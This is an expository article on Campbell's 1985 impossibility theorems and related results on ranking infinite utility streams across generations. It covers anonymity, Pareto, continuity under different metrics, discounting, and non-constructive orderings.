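# Campbell's impossibility theorems for social choice over infinitely many generations

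## What does it take to rank futures with infinitely many generations?

Campbell's impossibility theorems concern societies with infinitely many generations. They belong to social choice theory, the study of how to rank options on behalf of a whole society. Donald E. Campbell, an economist then at the University of Toronto, published the earliest of them in *Impossibility theorems and infinite horizon planning* (1985), where he proved that no ranking of infinite futures can treat all generations equally, respond to each one's welfare and be continuous in a sense that he defined. Between 1989 and 1992 he published a separate group of results about combining the preferences of infinitely many people or generations into one social ranking. The two groups are easy to confuse because they share much of their vocabulary.

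### Utility streams

A government that decides how fast to cut emissions, or how much of a mineral to leave in the ground, affects people for as long as there are people. If it stops the calculation at some date, say 2300, it has to justify that date and put a value on the capital, soil and climate that the people of 2300 pass on. Economists often avoid both problems by setting no end date. They do this to avoid treating any particular generation as the last, not because they predict that humanity will last forever. d’Aspremont (2007), in *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, adds that every future generation will in turn be the present one and can repeat the same reasoning.

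Each plan then has a *utility stream*, an infinite list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) in which xₜ is the welfare of generation t. D'Aspremont points out that using one number per generation treats each generation as a single individual, or as a cohort of identical people with identical shares. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, also holds population size constant and sets aside how each generation divides its resources.

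Adding up the numbers in each stream does not rank every pair of streams. The stream (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better for generation 1 than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and worse for nobody, yet both sum to infinity. Other streams, such as (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), have no sum, because the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Frank Ramsey, who wrote one of the first formal studies of the problem in 1928, thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight. According to Lauwers, he still used a discount rate in some of his investigations, because many feasible paths could reach the same infinite total and the undiscounted sum could not distinguish them.

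Discounting does repair the arithmetic. Pick a factor δ between 0 and 1 and score each stream by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}x_t .$$

The discounted sum is always finite as long as welfare levels stay within fixed bounds. But it gives (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) a score of 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) a score of only δ, purely because of the date. Nakamura (2025) notes in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* that at a discount of 1% per period, the welfare of people 100 periods away counts for about 37% of its actual value.

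### Equal treatment and Pareto

Most researchers in this field start from conditions and work out which rankings meet them, rather than proposing formulas and then finding fault with them. The ranking should usually be an *ordering*, which means that it compares every pair of streams (ties are fine) and is transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

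The standard condition of equal treatment is *finite anonymity*, which requires that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leave a stream equally good. Every discounted sum violates it by ranking (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 0, ...).

The requirement that a ranking respond to welfare has two main versions. *Strong Pareto* ranks one stream above another if some generation is better off and none is worse off. *Weak Pareto* applies only when every generation is better off. Both rank (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), but only strong Pareto ranks (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), because a single generation gains.

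Why stop at finitely many swaps? If equal treatment means that it doesn't matter who is in which position, any rearrangement ought to be harmless. Consider these two streams:

- x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

The streams x and y each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so y is a rearrangement of x. The ones of x go in order to generations 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the zeros go in order to generations 4, 6, 8 and so on. This uses every entry of x exactly once and gives every generation one entry. An anonymity condition that covered all rearrangements would therefore make x and y equally good. But strong Pareto makes y better, because generation 2 is better off in y and nobody is worse off, so no ranking can satisfy both conditions.

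Retreating to weak Pareto is not enough if welfare can take any integer value. The stream (0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...) contains every integer exactly once. Raising every generation's welfare by one gives (1, 2, 0, 3, −1, 4, −2, ...), which also contains every integer exactly once. The new stream is therefore a rearrangement of the original, even though every generation has gained.

For some restricted sets of welfare levels, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, constructed a ranking that is unaffected by any rearrangement of generations and places one stream above another when no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the better stream is the one with fewer generations at level 1. If those counts tie, the comparison moves to level 2, and so on up, stopping at the first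 level that infinitely many generations occupy. The construction works only if the possible levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which rules out the interval from 0 to 1. The ranking also violates strong Pareto, because it ties x and y above when 0 is the lowest level.

So the usual condition covers only finitely many swaps, which makes it a weak form of equal treatment. For example, it doesn't determine how (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) compares with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because no finite number of swaps turns one into the other.

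### Orderings without numbers

A *numerical welfare function* assigns each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. Every such function produces an ordering, but not every ordering can be produced this way, and much of what follows depends on that fact.

No numerical welfare function can express the lexicographic ordering, which compares two streams at the first generation where they differ and ranks higher the stream in which that generation is better off. Economists call it lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. It compares all streams transitively and satisfies strong Pareto, though it is grossly unfair to later generations. If welfare could be anything from 0 to 1 and some function f matched the ordering, then for each number a in that range, f would have to give (a, 1, 0, 0, ...) a higher value than (a, 0, 0, 0, ...), leaving a gap between the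 two values. Gaps for different a cannot overlap, since a larger a beats a smaller one whatever comes later. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible because there are more real numbers in that range than fractions.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some ordering satisfies both finite anonymity, a fairness condition, and strong Pareto, but his proof does not construct one.

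### Continuity

The lexicographic rule has another defect. Take the sequence of streams

(0, 1, 1, 1, ...), (½, 1, 1, 1, ...), (⅔, 1, 1, 1, ...), (¾, 1, 1, 1, ...), ...

in which generation 1's welfare climbs towards 1 and everyone else already has 1. The sequence converges to (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Compare its members with z = (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). Under the lexicographic rule z is better than every member of the sequence, because generation 1 has slightly more in z. But the limit is better than z, since generation 1 now ties and generation 2 decides. The verdict holds all the way along and then reverses at the end.

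An ordering is *lower semicontinuous* if any stream at least as good as every member of a converging sequence is also at least as good as the limit. It is *continuous* if, in addition, whenever every member of a converging sequence is at least as good as a given stream, the limit is too.

The practical argument for continuity is that nobody can describe a plan's effect on welfare exactly. With the lexicographic rule, an error of one part in a million in generation 1's welfare can decide whether all later generations get 1 or 0. Lauwers reports that Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who first derived discounting from axioms, also wanted continuity so that a small change in a prospect would not drastically change its rank. Nakamura goes further, treating continuity and completeness as normatively appealing and possibly essential for applied work, and prefers to weaken the Pareto condition instead.

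Lauwers also notes that a continuous ordering with strong Pareto always has a numerical welfare function. When welfare levels lie between 0 and 1, this can be shown by comparing any stream x with the constant streams (c, c, c, ...). At c = 1 the constant stream is at least as good as x, and at c = 0 it is at most as good. By continuity, the values of c for which it is at least as good form a closed set (one that contains all its limits), and so do the values for which it is at most as good. Together the two sets cover the whole interval, and an interval cannot be split into two separate closed pieces, so they share some c. The welfare function assigns this c to x, and strong Pareto makes it unique.

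All this depends on what "close" means. A *metric* measures how far apart two streams are; a *topology* specifies, more generally, which sequences converge to which limits. Koopmans and most of his successors used the *sup distance*, the largest gap between the two streams at any one generation (strictly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds). The sequence above converges to its limit under this metric. But suppose each stream gives 1 to the first k generations and 0 to everyone after them. As k grows, each generation eventually gets 1 and keeps it, but the sup distance to (1, 1, 1, ...) stays at 1 because some later generation always gets 0. This sequence would converge under a metric that counts differences at distant generations as small. The argument from small errors therefore supports continuity only to the extent that the differences a metric counts as small are ones a planner would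 consider small errors. Peter Diamond's 1965 theorem, that no ordering combines finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, uses the sup distance; Campbell's uses a different metric.

### Arrow's theorem and the other question

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 starts from preferences instead of welfare numbers. A *profile* is a list of preference orderings, one for each person, and an *aggregation rule* turns every admissible profile into one social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their now standard form. The rule must produce an ordering for every logically possible profile. If everybody strictly prefers one alternative to another, society must too (weak Pareto, now applied to preferences). How society ranks two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). There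 must be no *dictator*, a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Arrow proved that with finitely many people and at least three alternatives, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle instead of an ordering. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Ranking utility streams and aggregating preferences are different problems with different inputs, though people sometimes call impossibility theorems about either one "Arrovian". A ranking of streams takes welfare levels as given and comparable between generations. Lauwers states this as an assumption, and finite anonymity would make no sense without it. For example, finite anonymity makes (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) equally good. If the numbers for generation 2 alone are doubled, that generation still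 ranks everything as before, but the second stream becomes (0, 2, 0, 0, ...). Finite anonymity makes that as good as (2, 0, 0, 0, ...), which is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) by strong Pareto. So the second stream is now strictly better than the first, although nobody's preference ordering has changed. Arrow rejected comparisons of utility between people, and his rules use only orderings.

Bossert and Suzumura (2012), in *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice*, draw a further distinction between ranking streams for a single profile and for many. Koopmans and Diamond give each generation one fixed utility function, whereas an aggregation rule must produce a ranking for each of many possible profiles. Independence of irrelevant alternatives relates the rankings at different profiles, so it has no role when there is only one. Bossert and Suzumura's streams also differ in that they list what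 happens in each period rather than welfare numbers, and every generation has its own preferences over whole streams, including the periods when other generations live. They also stress that Arrow's conclusion depends on a finite population.

The term "social welfare function" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Dubey and Laguzzi use it for a function that assigns a number to a stream, while Arrow uses it for one that assigns a social ranking to a profile.

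D'Aspremont shows how the problem of aggregating preferences can be reduced to ranking utility streams. Following Amartya Sen, he requires the rule to take utility functions as inputs rather than orderings, which carry less information. Suppose that any combination of utility numbers can occur, that two alternatives are equally good if each person gets the same utility from both, and that the ranking of two alternatives depends only on the utilities at those two. Then only an alternative's list of utilities matters, and the rule reduces to a single ordering of such lists. Representing each generation by one number requires further conditions, and d'Aspremont argues that this step is not innocuous.

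Campbell's 1985 paper belongs to the work on ranking streams. It is indexed under topology, equity and continuity of social preference, and it cites Diamond's and Svensson's papers. His papers from 1989 to 1992 (listed in Campbell 2000, *Curriculum Vita*) belong to the work on aggregation. For example, *Arrow's theorem for economic environments and effective social preferences* (1989) deals with the allocation of private goods in an infinite society whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Quasitransitive intergenerational choice for economic environments* (1992) combines Arrow's independence condition with continuous social preferences and derives a finite oligarchy. Continuity appears in both lines of work, but in the later papers it is a property of society's ranking of economic outcomes, and there are no welfare levels to compare between generations.

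## What did Campbell prove in 1985, and how much rests on continuity?

Campbell's theorem follows the model of Diamond's, in which finite anonymity and strong Pareto conflict with continuity in the sup distance for streams of welfare levels between 0 and 1. The proof below simplifies an argument that Alcantud and Dubey (2016), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, adapted from the economists Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra.

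Build a stream x that starts with 0 and continues with blocks, where block N climbs to 1 in N equal steps:

x = (0, 1, ½, 1, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ...)

Let y be the same stream with generation 1 raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y is better than x. Take the hundredth block of x. Give its final 1 to generation 1, move the other 99 entries one place later, and put generation 1's old 0 at the front of the block. This only rearranges 101 generations, so by finite anonymity the result is exactly as good as x. It differs from y only in that each generation in the block has 0.01 less. Using block N instead makes the gap 1/N, so rearrangements of x come as close to y as we like. By lower semicontinuity, x is then at least as good as y, which contradicts strong Pareto.

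The trick is to spread a loss of one unit over N generations. The total loss is still one unit, however large N is, but the sup distance depends only on the largest individual loss.

### Campbell's metric and his theorem

In the Campbell metric, the distance between two streams is 1 divided by the number of the first generation at which they differ. The stream (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) is at distance ¼ from (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), and the distance would be the same if generation 4 had 0.999 instead of 0. A sequence of streams converges to a limit if, for every generation, its members eventually match the limit exactly up to that generation.

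As Alcantud and Dubey report it, Theorem 5 of *Impossibility theorems and infinite horizon planning* establishes that no ordering satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity is lower semicontinuous in this metric. A proof needs only two welfare levels. Swapping the 0 in (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) with the 1 at generation N gives a new stream that is as good as the old one, by finite anonymity. The new stream's distance from (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) is 1/N, so the swapped streams converge to (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) as N grows. Lower semicontinuity then implies that (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is at least as good as (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). This contradicts strong Pareto, because generation 1 is worse off in the first stream and nobody is better off.

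Nothing in this proof requires the ranking to compare every pair of streams, so allowing gaps in the ranking doesn't help. Nor does it help much to weaken the other conditions. Alcantud and Dubey replace finite anonymity with a one-sided condition, that a stream never improves when an earlier generation trades its welfare level for a later generation's higher one. A ranking could satisfy this and still favour later generations. They also assume only weak Pareto. Their example is

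x = (½, ¾, ⅞, ...) and y = (¾, ⅞, 15/16, ...).

Suppose we swap the ½ in x with the ¾ after it, then with the ⅞, and so on. Each swap moves a higher level to an earlier generation, so none is an improvement, and x is at least as good as every resulting stream. These streams converge to y in Campbell's metric, so by continuity x must be at least as good as y, even though every generation is better off in y.

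If the ordering is fully continuous, the Pareto conditions aren't needed. In a conference talk, *Ordering infinite utility streams*, Alcantud (2012) attributes to Campbell the result that the only anonymous ordering left is the one that ranks all streams equally. Given any two streams, let z be a third in which every welfare level from either stream occurs infinitely often. For any N, finitely many swaps can then make the first N entries of z match those of either original stream. By anonymity, each swapped version is as good as z, and as N grows these versions converge to the original they match. By continuity, z is therefore as good as each original, so the two originals are equally good.

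Continuity in the sup distance allows more rankings. For example, ranking streams by the welfare of their worst-off generation (strictly, by the greatest lower bound of their welfare levels) is anonymous and continuous in that distance, and it doesn't rank all streams equally. But it violates strong Pareto, since (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) ties with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).

### Planning without a best plan

Continuity also matters in practice because a continuous ordering is always effective, meaning that it has at least one best option in every nonempty compact set. (In a compact set of streams, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.) Three of Campbell's references deal with the existence of maximal elements (options that no other option beats), which reflects his interest in optimal plans. In 1989 he made effectiveness an explicit requirement in Arrow's setting.

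Effectiveness demands less than continuity, so one might hope that an anonymous and strongly Paretian ordering could at least be effective. In Campbell's metric it can't. Suppose that society can wait N generations and then enjoy N good ones:

- Plan 1 = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- Plan 2 = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- Plan 3 = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...)

Finite anonymity makes plan 2 as good as any other stream with two 1s and zeros elsewhere. Plan 3 has three 1s, so it is better, and in general each plan is better than the one before. The plans converge to (0, 0, 0, ...). Adding that stream to the list makes the set compact, but the stream is worse than every plan, so the set still has no best member. A society that follows this ranking always has a reason to wait longer, and if it always does, everybody ends up with zero.

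This argument doesn't assume that the ranking is continuous in any sense, but it does use Campbell's metric to make the set compact. In the sup distance, any two of these plans are one unit apart, so the set isn't compact and effectiveness doesn't guarantee a best plan. The planner still faces the same endless list under either metric.

### How the choice of metric changes the result

Two other metrics add up the gaps between two streams at all generations. Lars-Gunnar Svensson's metric caps the total at 1, while the product metric weights the gaps by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The table gives the distance of three streams from (0, 0, 0, ...).

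| Stream | Sup | Campbell | Svensson | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N for generation 1, 0 for the rest | 1/N | 1 | 1/N | 1/(2N) |
| 1 for generation N, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1/N | 1 | 1/2ᴺ |
| 1/N for each of the first N generations, 0 for the rest | 1/N | 1 | 1 | below 1/N |

As N grows, the stream in the first row converges to zero in the sup metric but not in Campbell's, and the reverse is true of the stream in the second row. Continuity in one metric therefore doesn't imply continuity in the other, and neither Diamond's theorem nor Campbell's is a special case of the other. Both theorems also apply to rankings that are continuous in the product metric. When welfare is between 0 and 1, a sequence that converges in either the sup metric or Campbell's also converges in the product metric, so a ranking that is continuous in the product metric is continuous in the other two.

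In 2008 Banerjee and Mitra identified which metrics produce an impossibility. Their condition concerns the unit simplex, the set of all streams of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. By Alcantud and Dubey's account, an ordering with finite anonymity, strong Pareto and lower semicontinuity exists exactly when the streams in the simplex all stay at least some fixed positive distance from the zero stream. In the sup distance, the streams in the third row of the table, which have N entries of 1/N, come arbitrarily close to the zero stream, and the impossibility follows by the block argument above. In Svensson's distance they stay at distance 1 from it, and Svensson had shown in 1980 that an ordering with both ethical conditions can be continuous in his metric.

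This theorem does not cover Campbell's metric, so Theorem 5 needs its own proof. Banerjee and Mitra assume that distance depends only on the sizes of the gaps, that larger gaps never reduce it, and that postponing the gaps never increases it. Campbell's metric satisfies all three assumptions. But Banerjee and Mitra also assume that the distance shrinks to zero when the gaps at a fixed, finite set of generations do, and the first row of the table shows that Campbell's metric violates this.

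Whether Svensson's metric is a satisfactory way out depends on why we wanted continuity. If we wanted it because a planner can't measure welfare exactly, his metric gives little protection. An error of one part in a thousand for every generation adds up to infinity, so the estimated stream and the true one are as far apart as any two streams can be, and the ranking can reverse even if it is continuous. Campbell's metric does no better here, since any error about generation 1 puts two streams at distance 1. Even the lexicographic ordering is continuous in his sense, because if two streams first differ at generation 5, no change after generation 5 can alter their ranking. Campbell's continuity would suit a planner who knows the near future exactly and the distant future hardly at all.

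In *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, Lauwers (1997) concluded that infinite streams have no natural topology and that the content of continuity is "manipulable". He favoured the product topology for effectiveness and the sup topology for equity. The examples above fit this view, although Diamond's theorem shows that continuity in the sup topology is still incompatible with equity once we add strong Pareto.

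Shinotsuka (1997), in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, compared Campbell's theorem with one of his own, which uses the Mackey topology. In this topology, streams converge to a limit if their largest weighted gap from it shrinks to zero for every choice of weights that fall to zero with the date. Total indifference is again the only preference that meets the conditions. Shinotsuka's equity condition, as Alcantud states it, is that two equally good streams remain equally good after the same finite rearrangement of both. His theorem requires strict preference only to be asymmetric (if x is better than y, y isn't better than x), whereas Campbell's assumes a full ordering.

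The two topologies are also independent when welfare has no upper limit. Give N² to generation N and 0 to everyone else. As N grows, this stream converges to zero in Campbell's metric, but with weights of 1/t its distance from zero is N, which grows without bound. When welfare is limited to between 0 and 1, there are no such examples, so any ranking that is continuous in Shinotsuka's sense is also continuous in Campbell's.

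Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation*, kept the sup distance and changed the equity condition. They required that a stream never be better than a version of itself in which finitely many generations share their welfare more equally. Take (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ...) and give each of the first n generations the average of their levels. The average is about 0.05 for n = 100, and the averaged streams converge to the zero stream as n grows. The original is better than the zero stream by weak Pareto. Semicontinuity then makes the original better than any stream close enough to zero, including some of its own averaged versions, which the equity condition forbids. This conflict arises even if the ranking is incomplete or intransitive.

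### Does Campbell's continuity already neglect the far future?

Svensson wrote that a continuity assumption for infinite streams "reflects a value judgement" as well as a mathematical one. For Campbell's metric it is possible to spell out the judgement. An ordering is continuous in his metric exactly when every strict preference between two streams has a cut-off date, after which no change to either stream can undo it. Graciela Chichilnisky later called this property a "dictatorship of the present". (It involves no dictator in Arrow's sense, because no single generation need get its way.)

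Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, studied a closely related property. They call a preference for x over y *eventually blind* if x is still preferred after any improvement to y that starts late enough, even when the improvement gets larger the longer it is delayed. Their main theorem is that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology in which all continuous preferences are eventually blind. Locally convex topologies are a standard class that includes the sup and product topologies, and the finest imposes the weakest continuity requirement. Campbell's topology isn't locally convex, which is also why Banerjee and Mitra's theorem doesn't cover it. But its continuous orderings are eventually blind too, because a change to y that starts after generation N moves y a distance of at most 1/(N + 1).

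This makes Theorem 5 much less surprising. Suppose that (1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (0, 1, 1, ...). Lower semicontinuity in Campbell's metric requires the first stream to stay better than the second even if we cut some sufficiently distant generation in the first from 1 to 0. A loss to that generation then matters less than the same loss to generation 1, which finite anonymity was meant to exclude. Someone who cares equally about all generations therefore has no reason to accept this continuity requirement.

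Diamond's theorem is much less exposed to this objection. In the sup distance, one unit of welfare counts as a full unit however late it arrives, and a continuous ordering needn't favour early generations, as the worst-off ranking illustrates. (Andrade and colleagues point out that it still may, since discounted sums are also continuous in the sup distance.) The endless list of plans also withstands the objection, because it has no best plan however we define closeness.

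### Accepting unequal weights

Many economists respond to these results by discounting the welfare of later generations, which gives up equal treatment. There is then a best plan. With a discount factor δ, the score of plan N is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = δᴺ, and this is highest when s is as close as possible to ½. For δ = 0.99, the best choice is plan 69. The drawback is the insensitivity to distant generations just described. If each generation's welfare lies between 0 and 1, all generations after the 1,000th can together add at most 0.0043 to a stream's score, while generation 1 alone can add 1.

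According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern's *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020), Kenneth Arrow came to accept discounting, perhaps reluctantly. He was influenced by the impossibility results and by how much people alive now might have to sacrifice to maximize an undiscounted sum. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small return to every later generation forever. Without discounting, investing more is always better, until the first generation has nothing left.

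Chichilnisky and colleagues are unpersuaded, and find it very hard to produce a serious ethical argument for counting a life less just because it begins later. They add that Tjalling Koopmans's original paper was about a single consumer's preferences over time. Diamond argued in a communication to Stern that if this line of work ruled out equity between generations, it shouldn't be used to decide whether to discount later generations' welfare.

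Their own proposal is to discount only for the chance that a generation never exists. Let σₜ be the probability that humanity survives past date t, and Uₜ the total welfare of generation t if it does. The criterion is to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sigma_t U_t .$$

Chichilnisky and colleagues derive it from a thought experiment in which an impartial person chooses without knowing who they will be. With infinitely many people, no lottery can give everyone the same positive chance of being chosen, so they instead equalize each person's chance conditional on that person's generation coming into existence. Such a lottery exists only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With an extinction risk of 0.1% per generation and a constant population, the expected total is 999 times the size of one generation. If population instead grows by 0.2% per generation,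 the expected total is infinite. They also need upper and lower limits on any individual's utility, and they set the utility of never existing at zero.

With a risk of 0.1% per generation and equal populations, the best of the plans above is number 693, which begins when the chance of survival has fallen to about one half. The criterion therefore gives later generations far more weight than a 1% discount does, but it doesn't refute Diamond or Campbell, because the weights still fall with the date and, as a ranking of streams, it violates finite anonymity. The lower weight can be defended as reflecting a real probability instead of a preference for earlier people, but only for hazards that policy can't noticeably change, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. Chichilnisky and colleagues define their background risk this way.

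It also depends on eventual extinction being certain. If humanity has some positive chance ω of lasting forever, the weights never fall below ω and the sum can again be infinite. They describe a mixed criterion for that case, which gives weight 1 − ω to a discounted sum and weight ω to the levels between which welfare fluctuates in the very long run. A change can reverse this criterion's ranking however late it begins, so the criterion isn't continuous in Campbell's metric. Its discounted part also still favours earlier generations.

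## What remains if continuity is dropped?

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some ordering satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, although it cannot be continuous in the sup distance or in Campbell's metric.

### Svensson's construction

The argument here comes from Greinecker and Nielsen's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to an earlier paper of the same name. They say it differs from Svensson's only in that his may create extra ties.

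1. Put two streams in the same group if finitely many swaps turn one into the other.
2. Rank one group above another if some stream in the first is better, by strong Pareto, than some stream in the second.
3. Extend this partial ranking to a complete ranking of all groups.
4. Rank streams as their groups rank, with ties inside each group.

Step 2 places (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) above (½, 0, 0, 0, ...), because a swap turns the first stream into (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). It never places a group above itself. Finitely many swaps leave the total welfare of the generations involved unchanged, so they cannot help one generation without hurting another. (Infinite rearrangements can, which is why the groups allow only finite ones.)

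But step 2 leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, ...). Step 3 fills these gaps with a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930: every partial ranking extends to a complete one that keeps all its strict rankings. To fill a single gap, we can rank the pair in either direction and add whatever transitivity then implies. This could create a cycle only if the partial ranking had already ranked the pair the other way. With uncountably many gaps, however, we have no rule for making all the choices, so we need the axiom of choice. By this axiom, any family of nonempty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can specify the function.

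Some of the resulting orderings are odd, since they can rank (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, ...). Larger groups prevent this. Two streams belong to the same group if the absolute differences between them have a finite sum, and the ordering ranks streams within a group by the sum of their signed differences. The second stream now ranks higher, by 0.8. One group ranks above another if moving from a stream in the lower group to a stream in the higher one brings infinite total gains and only finite total losses, and the result is the same whichever streams are chosen. Szpilrajn's lemma extends the ordering to the remaining cases, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), where gains and losses are both infinite.

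Rearranging finitely many generations doesn't change a total, so finite anonymity holds. If some generation gains and nobody loses, the new stream either has a higher total within the same group or belongs to a higher group, so strong Pareto holds. This ordering is even continuous in Svensson's metric, because streams in different groups are at the maximum distance from each other.

### No numerical welfare function

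Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical welfare function satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, say ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾, ⅕, ⅖, ⅗, ⅘ and so on, and assign the first to generation 1, the second to generation 2, and so forth. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives 1 to every generation whose fraction is below r and 0 to everyone else. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. For example:

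- x(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- z(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- x(0.4) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)

Strong Pareto implies that z(0.3) is better than x(0.3). It also implies, together with finite anonymity, that z(0.3) is worse than x(0.4). Finite anonymity means that swapping the first two entries of z(0.3) doesn't change how good it is. The stream x(0.4) has a 1 everywhere the swapped stream does, and also has 1s for infinitely many later generations whose fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.4, such as ⅜.

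The same argument works for any r and any larger number s, because z(r) has one more 1 than x(r) while x(s) has infinitely many more. A numerical welfare function would therefore assign increasing values to x(r), z(r), x(s) and z(s). The interval between the values of x(r) and z(r) could not overlap the one between the values of x(s) and z(s), so every real number between 0 and 1 would have its own separate interval. As with the lexicographic ordering, this is impossible because there aren't enough fractions to put one in each interval.

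Diamond's theorem follows, because every ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in the sup distance has a numerical welfare function. Campbell's theorem for fully continuous orderings also follows, because with only two welfare levels, continuity in his metric guarantees a numerical function.

A planner without a numerical function loses the standard techniques for finding the best feasible policy. But Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* that comparing streams pair by pair would be enough for policy, if somebody can state the ranking.

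### Rankings that nobody can write down

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, even if weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto. William Zame and Luc Lauwers confirmed versions of this conjecture using different methods.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that if each generation's welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, every ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto is non-measurable. This means that the set of all pairs of streams in which the first is at least as good as the second is so irregular that the standard theory of length and probability cannot assign it a size.

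Suppose that such an ordering were measurable and that two streams were drawn at random, with each generation's welfare equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Finite swaps never affect which stream is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, the chance that the first is better must be 0 or 1. The second has the same chance of being better, so both chances are 0 and the two streams tie with probability 1. So some stream x* ties with almost every other stream.

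Consider all streams in which each generation n has welfare of at most 1 − 1/4ⁿ, which make up about 69% of all streams. Raise generation n's welfare by half of 1/4ⁿ in each of them. No generation's welfare then exceeds 1, and the raised streams also make up about 69% of the total, since shifting a set doesn't change its size. Almost all the original streams tie with x*, so by weak Pareto almost all the raised ones are better than x*. A stream cannot both tie with x* and be better than it, yet the two groups together would make up more than 100% of all streams.

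Whether the ordering exists depends on the axioms of set theory. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms are the usual foundation, and most of economics needs only one weak addition to them, the axiom of dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each can depend on the last. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model in which these axioms hold and every set of real numbers is measurable, so the ordering doesn't exist there. It does exist wherever the full axiom of choice holds, by Svensson's theorem, so Zermelo–Fraenkel plus dependent choice can neither prove nor disprove its existence. Solovay's construction assumes the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. Greinecker and Nielsen cite later work, on a different kind of irregular set, that makes this assumption unnecessary.

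Zame also considered rankings defined by a set-theoretic formula. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that such a ranking satisfies both conditions. This is slightly weaker than saying that no formula defines a ranking that satisfies both. In Kurt Gödel's constructible universe, a model of the standard axioms, a formula arranges all streams in a definite sequence. The proof of Szpilrajn's lemma can use that sequence in place of arbitrary choices, so a formula does define such a ranking there.

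One of Zame's theorems states, incorrectly, that any ranking with finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen's ordering is a counterexample, because two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which has probability zero for two random streams. Zame's proof treated non-measurable sets as if their sizes could be added. His other theorems are unaffected, because their proofs start from the assumption that the ordering is measurable.

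In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) used only the welfare levels 0 and 1. He assumed finite anonymity and a Pareto condition that requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain and nobody loses. He showed that any ordering with both properties yields a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that Solovay's model contains no such set.

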